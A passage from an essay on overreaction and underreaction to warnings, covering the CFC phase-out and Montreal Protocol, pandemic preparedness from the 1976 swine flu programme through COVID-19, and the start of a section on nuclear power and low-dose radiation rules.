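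The American ban had reduced world production of the two main CFCs, but growth in other uses brought it back to roughly its 1974 level by 1987. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when regulation no longer seemed likely. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had forced the EPA to act on leaded petrol, sued the agency again, and the settlement committed the EPA to a decision on CFCs by late 1987.

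### The hole over Antarctica

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its processing software had flagged them as suspect, and the scientists in charge had not yet confirmed them.

No model had predicted anything like the ozone loss over Antarctica. The models treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases and predicted a slow loss, mostly at about 40 kilometres, but the Antarctic loss was rapid and much lower down. In 1986 Susan Solomon and her colleagues proposed an explanation that has held up. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, isolates the air over Antarctica, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud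 particles, compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive react with one another and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy the ozone within weeks.

The same chemistry makes the size of the hole vary with the weather. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the ozone treaties, attributes the large hole of 2026 mainly to an unusually strong and persistent vortex.

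### The Montreal Protocol

Two months before the British report, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Negotiations on limits began in earnest in late 1986. The United States wanted deep cuts, while the European Community, whose producers exported a lot of CFCs, preferred a cap. In April 1987, modellers meeting at Würzburg, in West Germany, compared their results and agreed that freezing the main CFCs alone would still allow some depletion.

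Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their reasoning because scientists could not yet explain it. Officially, the treaty was therefore based on the models, though the hole surely made ministers more attentive.

The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also agreed to freeze consumption of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, which made staying out unattractive. Members promised to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science.

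A 50% cut in CFC emissions was not enough for the ozone layer to recover, because a long-lived gas keeps accumulating until emissions fall to the rate at which the atmosphere removes it. If the air holds 100 units of a gas that lasts about a century, it loses about 1 unit a year. If factories emit 5 units a year, the total rises by 4. Halving emissions to 2.5 units still leaves it rising by 1.5 a year, and stopping the rise takes an 80% cut. EPA analysts estimated that stabilising chlorine from CFC-12, one of the main CFCs, would take a cut of about 85%.

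While diplomats were finishing the treaty, researchers flew aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply just where chlorine monoxide rose. In March 1988 a panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that chlorine from industrial chemicals was the main cause of the hole. The panel also reported that ozone had thinned by a few per cent over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

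Governments then used the review clause. In London in 1990 they replaced the halving of CFCs with a full phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 and added controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation of substitutes.

### DuPont, the substitutes and the bill

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs until 1986, when it announced support for an international cap on their growth. Its scientists had said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if the market would pay for them. In early March 1988, after three senators reminded the company's chairman of the 1975 promise, he told them that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, nine days after the panel's findings, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

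Some writers attribute this to profit, because DuPont was further ahead on substitutes than its competitors and a worldwide rule would create a market for them. That probably explains why it preferred a treaty to American rules that would have burdened only American firms. It explains the timing less well, since DuPont's commercial position barely changed between the first and last weeks of March 1988. CFCs brought in only a few per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to keep its promise.

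A CFC phase-out was always going to cost much less than the $135 billion that opponents of regulation often cited, which was the value of American equipment that relied on CFCs. Owners could keep most of these machines running on recycled or stockpiled CFCs until they wore out. By 1993 the EPA's estimated cost per kilogram for eliminating CFCs was lower than its 1988 estimate for halving them. Electronics firms, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, found they could use water instead or change the solder so the boards needed no cleaning, and some saved money. Studies have found that forecasts of regulatory costs tend to be too high.

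The CFC phase-out did have some harmful effects that few people had looked for. American regulators withdrew asthma inhalers containing CFCs at the end of 2008, although inhalers had used very little of the chemical. Patents protected the replacements, and patients paid considerably more. Some CFC substitutes also warm the climate, including hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and cars. Governments agreed to phase down HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs warm the climate too, so the original phase-out still reduced warming overall.

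### The world avoided

Researchers estimate what the treaty achieved by simulating the atmosphere without limits on CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) uses a NASA model that links chemistry with winds and temperature, and assumes that emissions grow steadily for decades. In the simulation, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stays roughly constant until about 2053, then collapses to near zero by 2058. Ozone loss elsewhere changes the circulation, so more air rises over the tropics and cools, becoming cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the radiation that burns skin more than doubles in summer at northern mid-latitudes, where most Europeans and North Americans live.

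All-geo's *It's official*, a geologist's commentary on the study, points out that the model left out the effect of the extra CFCs, which are greenhouse gases, on sea surface temperatures and did not settle how more ultraviolet light would change the chemistry of the lower atmosphere.

Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) studied a shorter period, which makes their results easier to trust. They ran a chemical model with recorded winds and temperatures and changed only the amount of chlorine and bromine. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been considerably larger by the early 2010s, and the cold spring of 2011 would have opened a hole over the Arctic. Young and colleagues (2021) extended the calculation to plants. Stronger ultraviolet light slows plant growth, so forests and soils would have stored much less carbon, which would have added to the warming from the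 CFCs themselves. The size of that effect depends on how much growth plants lose for a given rise in ultraviolet light, and experimental estimates of that loss are quite uncertain.

The EPA uses simulations like these to estimate cases of disease. Its model calculates the ozone loss at each latitude, the extra ultraviolet light reaching the ground, and the resulting illness by age and birth year. For Americans born between 1890 and 2100, the EPA estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent hundreds of millions of skin cancers, a few million deaths from skin cancer and tens of millions of cataracts. Most of these cancers are types that rarely kill, and the model assumes that people would not have stayed indoors more or worn more sunscreen as ultraviolet light increased.

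All these results depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Growth of 3% a year, for instance, doubles production about every 23 years and multiplies it roughly fifteenfold between 1974 and 2065. Newman's simulation assumes that governments would have done nothing through decades of ozone loss. But they knew about the ozone hole from 1985 and its cause soon after, so without the Protocol they would very probably have signed a similar treaty some years later. The long-run figures show how dangerous CFCs were, but the benefit of signing in 1987 rather than later is much smaller. The Chipperfield results are a better guide to that benefit because they cover only about a quarter of a century.

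### Recovery

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, but the chemicals are declining slowly in the atmosphere. Steinbrecht (2026) dates the start of the decline to about 2000. Since then, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to what it was before the ozone hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

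The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single season is little evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a maximum ozone deficit of 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. Weather systems that usually disturb the vortex had been weak that August and September. Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their peak. The 2026 hole was also shallower than earlier large holes. CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*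 (2026) gives the lowest reading over the South Pole as 105 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead, compared with a record of 92 in 2006.

The 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries kept their policies in place. ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later estimate of the 2070s for the Antarctic hole. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

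An exemption in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators left out chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leak at typically 3.6%, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Together, the higher leak rate and the growth in use make the leak about 19 times what it would have been at the assumed rate and 2000 volumes. If the leaks continue, the ozone layer at mid-latitudes could recover 7 years later than expected, with a range of 6 to 11.

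Enforcing the treaty depends on measuring the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when they should have been near zero, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where emissions then fell. But the monitoring network covers some regions poorly. At their November 2026 meeting, the treaty's members discussed adding stations there but could not agree on how to run them.

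### Costly delay or early action

Farman, who led the team at Halley Bay, wrote the chapter on ozone in the European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which treats the case as a warning that governments took too long to act on. Supporters of this reading point to the emissions in the thirteen years between the 1974 warning and the treaty. Benedick instead saw the treaty as a successful example of acting under uncertainty, because governments agreed to expensive cuts before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole. Stolarski, one of the two scientists who first described the chlorine chain, told NASA Earth Observatory that the treaty had worked better than he expected.

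Judged by the outcome, governments did underreact. The harm is nearly irreversible within a lifetime, since more than 40% of the CFC-12 released in 1980 will still be in the air in 2066. Researchers define recovery as a return to 1980 conditions because the ozone hole barely existed then. If every country had stopped using CFCs by the late 1970s, which no government proposed, chlorine might never have risen far enough above its 1980 level to produce a large hole each spring.

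There seems to be no published estimate of the harm caused by the delay. The world-avoided studies compare the treaty with no treaty, whereas an estimate of the delay's harm would compare it with an earlier treaty and would be far smaller than the EPA's totals. Velders and colleagues (2007) came closest by modelling emissions as they might have been if Molina and Rowland had never published. Their results show how much the early response to that paper reduced emissions, mainly through the switch away from spray cans, and this counts in favour of the governments that acted in the 1970s.

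The evidence available to officials changed over the period. The United States acted quickly when it banned most sprays four years after a theoretical paper, before anyone had observed damage. In 1987 governments agreed to cuts without waiting for the aircraft results, and they included a review that let them correct the cuts within three years. The response from 1980 to 1985 is harder to defend. Falling estimates of damage were a fair reason not to ban refrigerants outright, since a ban would have been costly, but they did not justify letting production grow again or leaving substitutes undeveloped. A cap on total use or public money for research would have been cheap, and useful even if the 1984 estimate had been right. DuPont thought in 1986 that substitutes needed about five years. Had the work continued from 1980 at that pace, they might have been ready in 1985, when Farman's team published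 its measurements.

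## Pandemic preparedness: false alarms and late responses

CFCs built up in the air over decades, so governments that moved late could still prevent most of the damage. A new virus can circle the world in weeks. Most of what protects people, such as vaccine factories, stocks of masks and laboratories that can spot an unfamiliar infection, has to exist before anyone knows which virus is coming. A government can therefore underreact for years without anyone noticing. When it does act on a warning, the virus may die out by itself.

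Preparedness is hard to fund because its cost comes every year, while its benefit is very large but rare. If a severe pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the chance of one starting during a five-year government is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. About nineteen in twenty such governments would pay for protection that nobody used while they were in office, and a government that cut the budget would usually leave office before a pandemic exposed the harm.

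Private firms don't build enough spare vaccine capacity on their own, because prices reflect little of its value to society. COVID-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40, while economists estimated that the capacity to make one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Countries also have a reason to wait for others to pay for factories, since a country that enters a pandemic with its own leaves more of the scarce supply for everyone else.

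### A worked estimate

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimate what it would be worth to build vaccine factories before the next pandemic. They start with how often pandemics happen. Severe ones are too rare to count directly, so they use a distribution that other researchers fitted to epidemics since 1600 to work out how deadly an epidemic is likely to be, and the last 20 years of the data to work out how often epidemics occur. Seven of those years had a detectable one. Under the fitted distribution, about 2.7% of epidemics kill at least as large a share of the world's population per year as COVID-19 did. The yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale is therefore

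7/20 × 0.027 ≈ 0.0096, or about 1%

This figure is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that COVID-19 killed 0.32 people per thousand each year, or about 7.5 million over three years. Glennerster and colleagues also list a toll of 21.3 million, and with that toll the same formula makes a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 roughly a one-in-215-year event. The discrepancy has less effect on the expected loss, which they add up over epidemics of every size.

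They then value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average, use five past epidemics to estimate how much economic output falls as deaths rise, and add the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. The expected loss comes to $712 billion a year, 73% of it from deaths. This figure averages many quiet years with a few terrible ones. Discounted at 4%, all future losses are worth about $17.8 trillion today ($712 billion / 0.04).

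The proposed programme would cost about $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards. It would give the world enough capacity to vaccinate 70% of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for a pandemic before building. The comparison runs only to the end of the next major pandemic:

| Present value, billions of 2021 dollars | Build in advance | Build once the pandemic starts | Difference |
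|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after renting out spare capacity | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Losses avoided | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The extra $539 billion is about 6% of the $8.4 trillion that Glennerster and colleagues expect the next major pandemic to cost, so the programme would pay for itself even if it prevented only a small part of the harm. They already assume a 20% chance that no vaccine works, and that vaccines can relieve only half the remaining damage.

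The programme is worthwhile unless pandemics are about 20 times rarer than the model assumes, but the size of the expected loss is much less certain. Halving the probability of a pandemic cuts the loss to $356 billion a year, while a discount rate of 2% raises it to $2.1 trillion. The estimate also depends on how severe a pandemic can be, because deaths in the worst pandemics account for most of the loss. The main estimate caps the death toll at the highest credible figure for the 1918 flu, and removing that cap roughly doubles the loss.

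The model's weak point is that the spare capacity may not work when needed. During COVID-19, the American company Emergent BioSolutions, which had a contract to hold capacity in reserve, failed to deliver vaccine because of contamination. Glennerster and colleagues suggest using such factories to make other vaccines between pandemics.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. Most virus samples from the base were the ordinary flu then circulating, but a few were a new strain that came from pigs and resembled the 1918 virus. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, report that blood tests showed the new strain had spread among more than 200 recruits. Surveillance in the surrounding communities found no further cases.

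In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection, Hansen and Tickner describe several theories that made a pandemic seem due. One held that new strains appeared in small numbers at the end of one flu season and returned in force the next. Epidemics in the United States in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, although an exact eleven-year cycle would have put the next one in 1979. Another theory held that dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years, and almost 60 had passed since 1918. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, either. All this rested on very few cases, since scientists had closely observed only three pandemics.

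The decision began on 10 March, when David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), met with his committee of outside vaccine experts. According to *Sencer Decides*, a chapter of the study that Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the government in 1978, most of the members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but none said so at the time. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine, but nobody answered him.

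Sencer and his staff had rejected the idea of stockpiling the vaccine the day before, because a vaccine takes two weeks to produce immunity, while flu makes people ill within days and could spread across the country by plane. Past experience supported their decision. In 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began, and in 1968 scientists noticed the new strain too late. A colleague also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while vaccine sat in a refrigerator.

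Sencer then wrote his superiors a memo with four options, arranging the arguments to favour the one he wanted, in which the government would buy vaccine for everyone and states and private doctors would administer it. He put the cost at $134 million. Manufacturers needed a decision within two weeks because they were about to slaughter the roosters that fertilised the eggs used to make vaccine. Sencer applied the same deadline to the decision to vaccinate the population, although that decision could have waited for months.

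In their 2006 account, Sencer and Millar, who both helped run the programme, wrote that the CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that a member of the health secretary's staff had raised it with the White House. But Sencer's own memo listed the 1918 death toll of 450,000 Americans as its second fact.

President Gerald Ford met a group of leading scientists on 24 March, and they unanimously backed the plan. He announced it straight afterwards and asked Congress for $135 million. The programme continued even though two studies soon suggested that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and monkeys in an American study became only slightly ill.

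The 1976 swine flu vaccination program ran into trouble before public vaccinations began. In trials, children did not respond to a single dose. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government covered claims for side effects. In January, before the Fort Dix outbreak, the CDC had proposed a law to compensate people injured by vaccines, but the Surgeon General's office had returned it with the note "This is not a problem." In August, Congress took less than a week to pass a liability law after an unexplained illness killed men who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. The illness turned out to be a new disease, Legionnaires' disease.

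Soon after mass vaccination began in the autumn, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh. Investigators found no link to the vaccine, but newspapers had already sensationalised the deaths. Doctors then began to report that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which nerve damage causes weakness and sometimes paralysis. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December, after it had vaccinated 40 to 45 million people in about ten weeks. Swine flu did not appear anywhere in the world that winter, and in February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

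Later estimates put the risk at about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies 400 to 450 cases. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at about one in two million, or about 20 people. Federal and state agencies spent about $124 million on the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the settlements and legal costs probably came to another $100 million.

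### Buying the vaccine and injecting it

The programme turned out to be an overreaction, and Hansen and Tickner count it as one of only four genuine regulatory false positives. It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable. The 1968 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $3.9 billion and the 1957 pandemic $7 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 7% (135/1,950) for one like 1968, or about 4% (135/3,500) for one like 1957. The committee's private estimates of 2% to 20% fall on both sides of these thresholds. Any chance of a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 would lower the threshold further.

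But that compares vaccinating everyone with doing nothing, and Alexander had pointed to a third option, which was to buy the vaccine and hold it until a second outbreak. The vaccine accounted for about $100 million of the budget. Buying it made it possible to vaccinate everyone, while injecting it into healthy people before a second outbreak added side effects, lawsuits and much public suspicion. In *Reflections*, a later chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the two decisions should have been separate, with a second outbreak of a stated size as the trigger for injections. They accept that some people would have had to die before injections began. Some state officials who doubted the programme said they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of a new outbreak.

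Two months is slow when a flu wave is spreading, so stockpiling the vaccine would have led to more deaths in a real pandemic. I still think most committee members would have chosen to stockpile if they had stated their odds aloud, because they put the chance of a pandemic at only 2% to 20%. Sencer and Millar concede that the decision to start injections is "worthy of serious question and debate", but argue that when lives are at stake it is better to err towards overreaction.

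### The 2009 pandemic and the charge of exaggeration

The next alarm was over a virus that did spread. In spring 2009, doctors traced an outbreak of unexplained pneumonia in Mexico, with 59 deaths in Mexico City alone, to a new H1N1 flu virus, also from pigs. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June, based on how widely the virus had spread and not on any increase in the severity of the illness (Lister and Redhead, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, 2009).

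Most people who caught the 2009 H1N1 flu recovered easily, and in 2010 the *BMJ* and a committee of the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the threat. They pointed out that some of WHO's advisers had ties to drug companies, and that WHO had recently removed from its website a description of pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. Governments had ordered far more vaccine than people wanted.

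WHO commissioned a review chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had also studied the 1976 programme. His committee reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but it criticised WHO for keeping its emergency advisers' names secret and for having no clear measure of severity. The lack of a severity measure explains much of the dispute, because officials used "pandemic" to mean a virus that had spread widely, while the public took it to mean a deadly one.

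The death toll was also higher than it first seemed. Laboratories confirmed fewer than 20,000 deaths, but Dawood and colleagues (2012) estimated more than ten times as many, with most of the victims under 65. That total is comparable to an ordinary flu season's, but the victims lost many more years of life.

The 2009 vaccine did less harm than the 1976 vaccine. *Lighting Strikes Twice*, a medical case report, puts the extra risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome at one to three cases per million people vaccinated, compared with ten per million in 1976. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Adjuvanted Pandemic Influenza A (H1N1) 2009 Vaccines*, a study of seven European countries, at first found the syndrome 3.5 times as common in the six weeks after vaccination, but the figure fell to 1.9 after adjusting for the time of year and for doctors' reluctance to vaccinate people who had already had it. One brand,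 Pandemrix, also caused narcolepsy in some children and teenagers.

In the United States, most of the vaccine arrived after the autumn wave had peaked. Governments bought more vaccine than they needed for a mild virus, and it would have come too late if the virus had been severe.

### Whether the false alarms weakened later preparation

Neustadt and Fineberg predicted that after 1976 people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf whenever it proposed something new in preventive medicine. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* quotes a claim that the episode "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". This is plausible, but the effect is hard to separate from the general loss of trust in American government in the 1970s, and disliking flu vaccine does not necessarily mean refusing to fund pandemic preparations.

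American spending on pandemic preparedness is evidence against a lasting effect from the 1976 swine flu programme. The *Pandemic Influenza Working Group Detailed Report* from NBSB, a federal advisory board, describes how Congress created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) about three decades after the programme. Hurricane Katrina and a 2004 flu vaccine shortage had exposed gaps in preparedness. BioCentury's *Relieving the swine strain* (2009) reports that after five years of planning for bird flu, the country was on course to be thoroughly prepared by 2012. Little in the record shows that the 1976 programme caused the long gap before BARDA's creation. The programme also left behind a national disease surveillance system.

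The best evidence that a false alarm weakened later preparedness comes from France after 2009. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister, was ridiculed for buying far more vaccine than the country used. France had over a billion masks in storage at the time, and by early 2020 only a small fraction remained. The timing is consistent with the ridicule discouraging stockpiling, but in 2013 the government also made employers responsible for their own workers' masks, which would have shrunk the state's stock anyway. The United States handed out much of its stock of protective masks in 2009 and did not fully replace them. Tight budgets explain that at least as well as embarrassment does.

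### COVID-19: what governments spent and what they lost

In 2016 an international commission of experts asked governments for a few billion dollars a year to prepare for pandemics, but the governments did not provide it. Before 2020, international aid for preparedness was a few hundred million dollars a year, about 1% of all health aid.

Glennerster and colleagues cite estimates that the pandemic cut world output by $13.8 trillion by 2024 and that school closures will cost pupils $10 trillion to $17 trillion in lifetime earnings. WHO put excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, at almost 15 million for 2020 and 2021. The output loss alone is 230 times the $60 billion cost of the vaccine programme. The programme might not have prevented most of that loss, though, because it would have shortened the wait for vaccines by months and could not have prevented the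 first wave.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on planning in July 2024. It found that the British government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's strategy, which dated from 2011, assumed a flu that the country could not stop, and focused on coping with the illness and deaths. It made little provision for mass testing, contact tracing or border closures, all of which can work against a virus that spreads more slowly than flu. Ministers had also let work on pandemics lapse while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. More spending alone would not have fixed this underreaction, because the money would have gone to preparing for flu.

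### The timing of the first British lockdown

The inquiry's second main report, published in November 2025, covered decisions during the pandemic. It described the response as too little, too late, and February 2020 as a lost month. Many commentators were still comparing the virus to seasonal flu that month, a misjudgement that people now cite in arguments about AI. Ministers advised the public to avoid unnecessary contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry concluded that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about half of the deaths in England's first wave, or more than 20,000.

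That estimate relies on modelling from Imperial College London. The modellers fitted an epidemic model to hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys to reconstruct how fast the virus spread each day. They then moved the fall in transmission a week earlier and ran the model again. First-wave deaths are roughly proportional to the number of people infected when transmission falls, so a delay of one doubling time doubles the number of deaths. In mid-March infections had been doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay at that pace would have multiplied deaths by about four. Their estimate is lower, a doubling, because people had already begun to stay at home after 16 March.

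Critics have raised several objections:

- The calculation assumes that people would have obeyed a lockdown just as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died.
- The statistician Simon Wood reconstructed infections from death records and argued that they were probably already falling before the full lockdown began. If so, the legal order deserves less of the credit, and issuing it earlier would have saved fewer lives.
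- The estimate stops in the summer of 2020. Some of the people who escaped infection in the first wave would have caught the virus in the second, before they could be vaccinated.

The last objection is weaker than it sounds. Treatment had improved by the second wave and vaccines arrived in the middle of it, so a delayed infection was less likely to kill. Wood's objection is more serious, but it concerns which measure worked, and earlier voluntary restrictions would also have saved lives. It seems safe to conclude that acting earlier would have saved lives, though the estimate of how many could be well off. The inquiry thought the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had brought in milder restrictions sooner.

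Ministers could not have known exactly how much harm the delay would do, but they had seen Italian hospitals overflow and Italy lock down nationally on 9 March. Their scientific advisers had also overestimated how long infections took to double, which made the delay seem less harmful than it was.

### Too much caution in the same pandemic

Governments also overreacted during COVID-19, most clearly by keeping schools closed too long. Closing them in March 2020 was reasonable because children spread flu efficiently and nobody yet knew whether they spread this virus as easily. By that autumn, doctors knew that the virus rarely made children seriously ill, and several European countries had reopened schools without an obvious surge in cases. Many other countries kept schools closed for much longer. Uganda did not fully reopen its schools until January 2022.

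Engzell, Frey and Verhagen (2021) compared Dutch pupils' test results before and after an eight-week closure with the same period in earlier years. Pupils made little or no progress at home, and those from less educated families lost the most ground, even though the Netherlands has excellent internet access. Glennerster and colleagues go beyond test results by using earnings estimates that assume a year of lost schooling lowers pay for life. They also attribute the whole loss to the pandemic, although the response caused part of it. The same estimate of trillions in losses can therefore support an argument for preparedness or against long closures.

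Regulators' vaccine pauses were shorter but came at a worse moment. In March 2021 Denmark, Germany, France, Italy and other European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, and in April the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine for ten days. The clots proved to be a real side effect, so the alarm was not false, but whether stopping was the right response depends on the recipient's age.

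Suppose, for illustration, that the vaccine kills two people per million, that one unvaccinated person in 1,000 catches the virus each week, and that it kills one infected 65-year-old in 100 but one infected 25-year-old in 10,000. Each week of delay leads to ten deaths per million 65-year-olds and 0.1 per million 25-year-olds. A pause therefore causes more deaths than the vaccine would after less than two days for the older group, but only after 20 weeks for the younger group. Most countries that resumed the vaccine set an age limit, which fits this reasoning, but they could have done so without stopping vaccination for everyone.

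Suspending vaccination in December 1976 did almost no harm because swine flu was not spreading. Sencer and Millar observe that if it had been, the benefit of the vaccine would have far outweighed the small risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In 2021, suspending the AstraZeneca vaccine reduced protection during a wave, and surveys in several of the countries found that confidence in the vaccine dropped sharply.

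### Why the preparedness rankings seemed to fail

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Both then had high COVID-19 death rates, and early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths, which made preparation seem useless or even harmful.

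Much of that pattern arose because richer countries, which scored well, tested more people, recorded deaths more completely and had older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed older people. When Ledesma and colleagues (2023) used estimates of excess deaths instead of reported deaths and adjusted for age, the relationship reversed, with better-prepared countries tending to lose fewer people. One of the index's creators took part in that study, so it is not fully independent.

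A separate analysis in *The Lancet* in 2022 found no clear link between preparedness scores and infection rates. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. The two results are compatible if laboratories and hospitals help only where leaders use them and the public cooperates. That would also explain the poor American result, though these conditions are easier to recognize afterward than to include in an index.

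### The Pandemic Agreement and American funding

Governments' main joint response to COVID-19 is the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. No country can ratify it yet, because members have not agreed on an annex about sharing pathogens. Under the annex, countries that find a dangerous virus would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and in return would get some of the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators asked for more time in May 2026.

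The dispute is largely over enforcement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want companies to be able to use the sequences anonymously. Poorer countries object that nobody could then enforce a company's obligations. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, describes some convergence at the September session but no consensus, even on which pathogens the annex should cover. After a further session in November, members aim to submit the text to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

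The United States, once WHO's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. In August 2025, the US health department had announced that BARDA would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, saying that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. Manufacturers can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus faster than most other kinds, and Glennerster and colleagues assign a third of their proposed capacity to them. In 2023, they warned that companies were closing mRNA production lines as demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell.

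## Nuclear power: why building slowed and what that cost

Nuclear power is the usual example of an overreaction that lasted for decades, whereas governments could have ended the long school closures within weeks. Reactors generate electricity from the heat of splitting uranium atoms, which produces no smoke and very little carbon dioxide. They also leave long-lived radioactive waste, and a reactor can contaminate a wide area if its fuel overheats. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) counts 363 working reactors in 1985, after 25 years of rapid growth. There are about 440 today.

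People who call this an overreaction blame a chain of causes. Regulators assume that any dose of radiation can cause cancer, so they require firms to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Almost any dose can be reduced further, so the rules kept tightening, often while plants were half built. Builders had to redo finished work, which delayed construction and raised costs. Electricity companies then stopped ordering reactors and burned more coal and gas, and the extra air pollution killed people. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

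### Radiation at low doses

The linear no-threshold model assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the radiation dose, with no safe level. American regulators measure doses in millirems, and a common rule of thumb is that every 100,000 millirems adds a 5% chance of fatal cancer. The table applies this rule to doses listed in *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

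| Source of radiation | Dose in millirems | Extra risk of fatal cancer under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Living within a few miles of a nuclear plant for a year | 0.1 | 1 in 20 million |
| Chest X-ray | 2 | 1 in 1 million |
| Yearly American limit for a member of the public | 100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average American's yearly dose, half of it natural | 620 | 1 in 3,200 |
| CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis | 770 | 1 in 2,600 |
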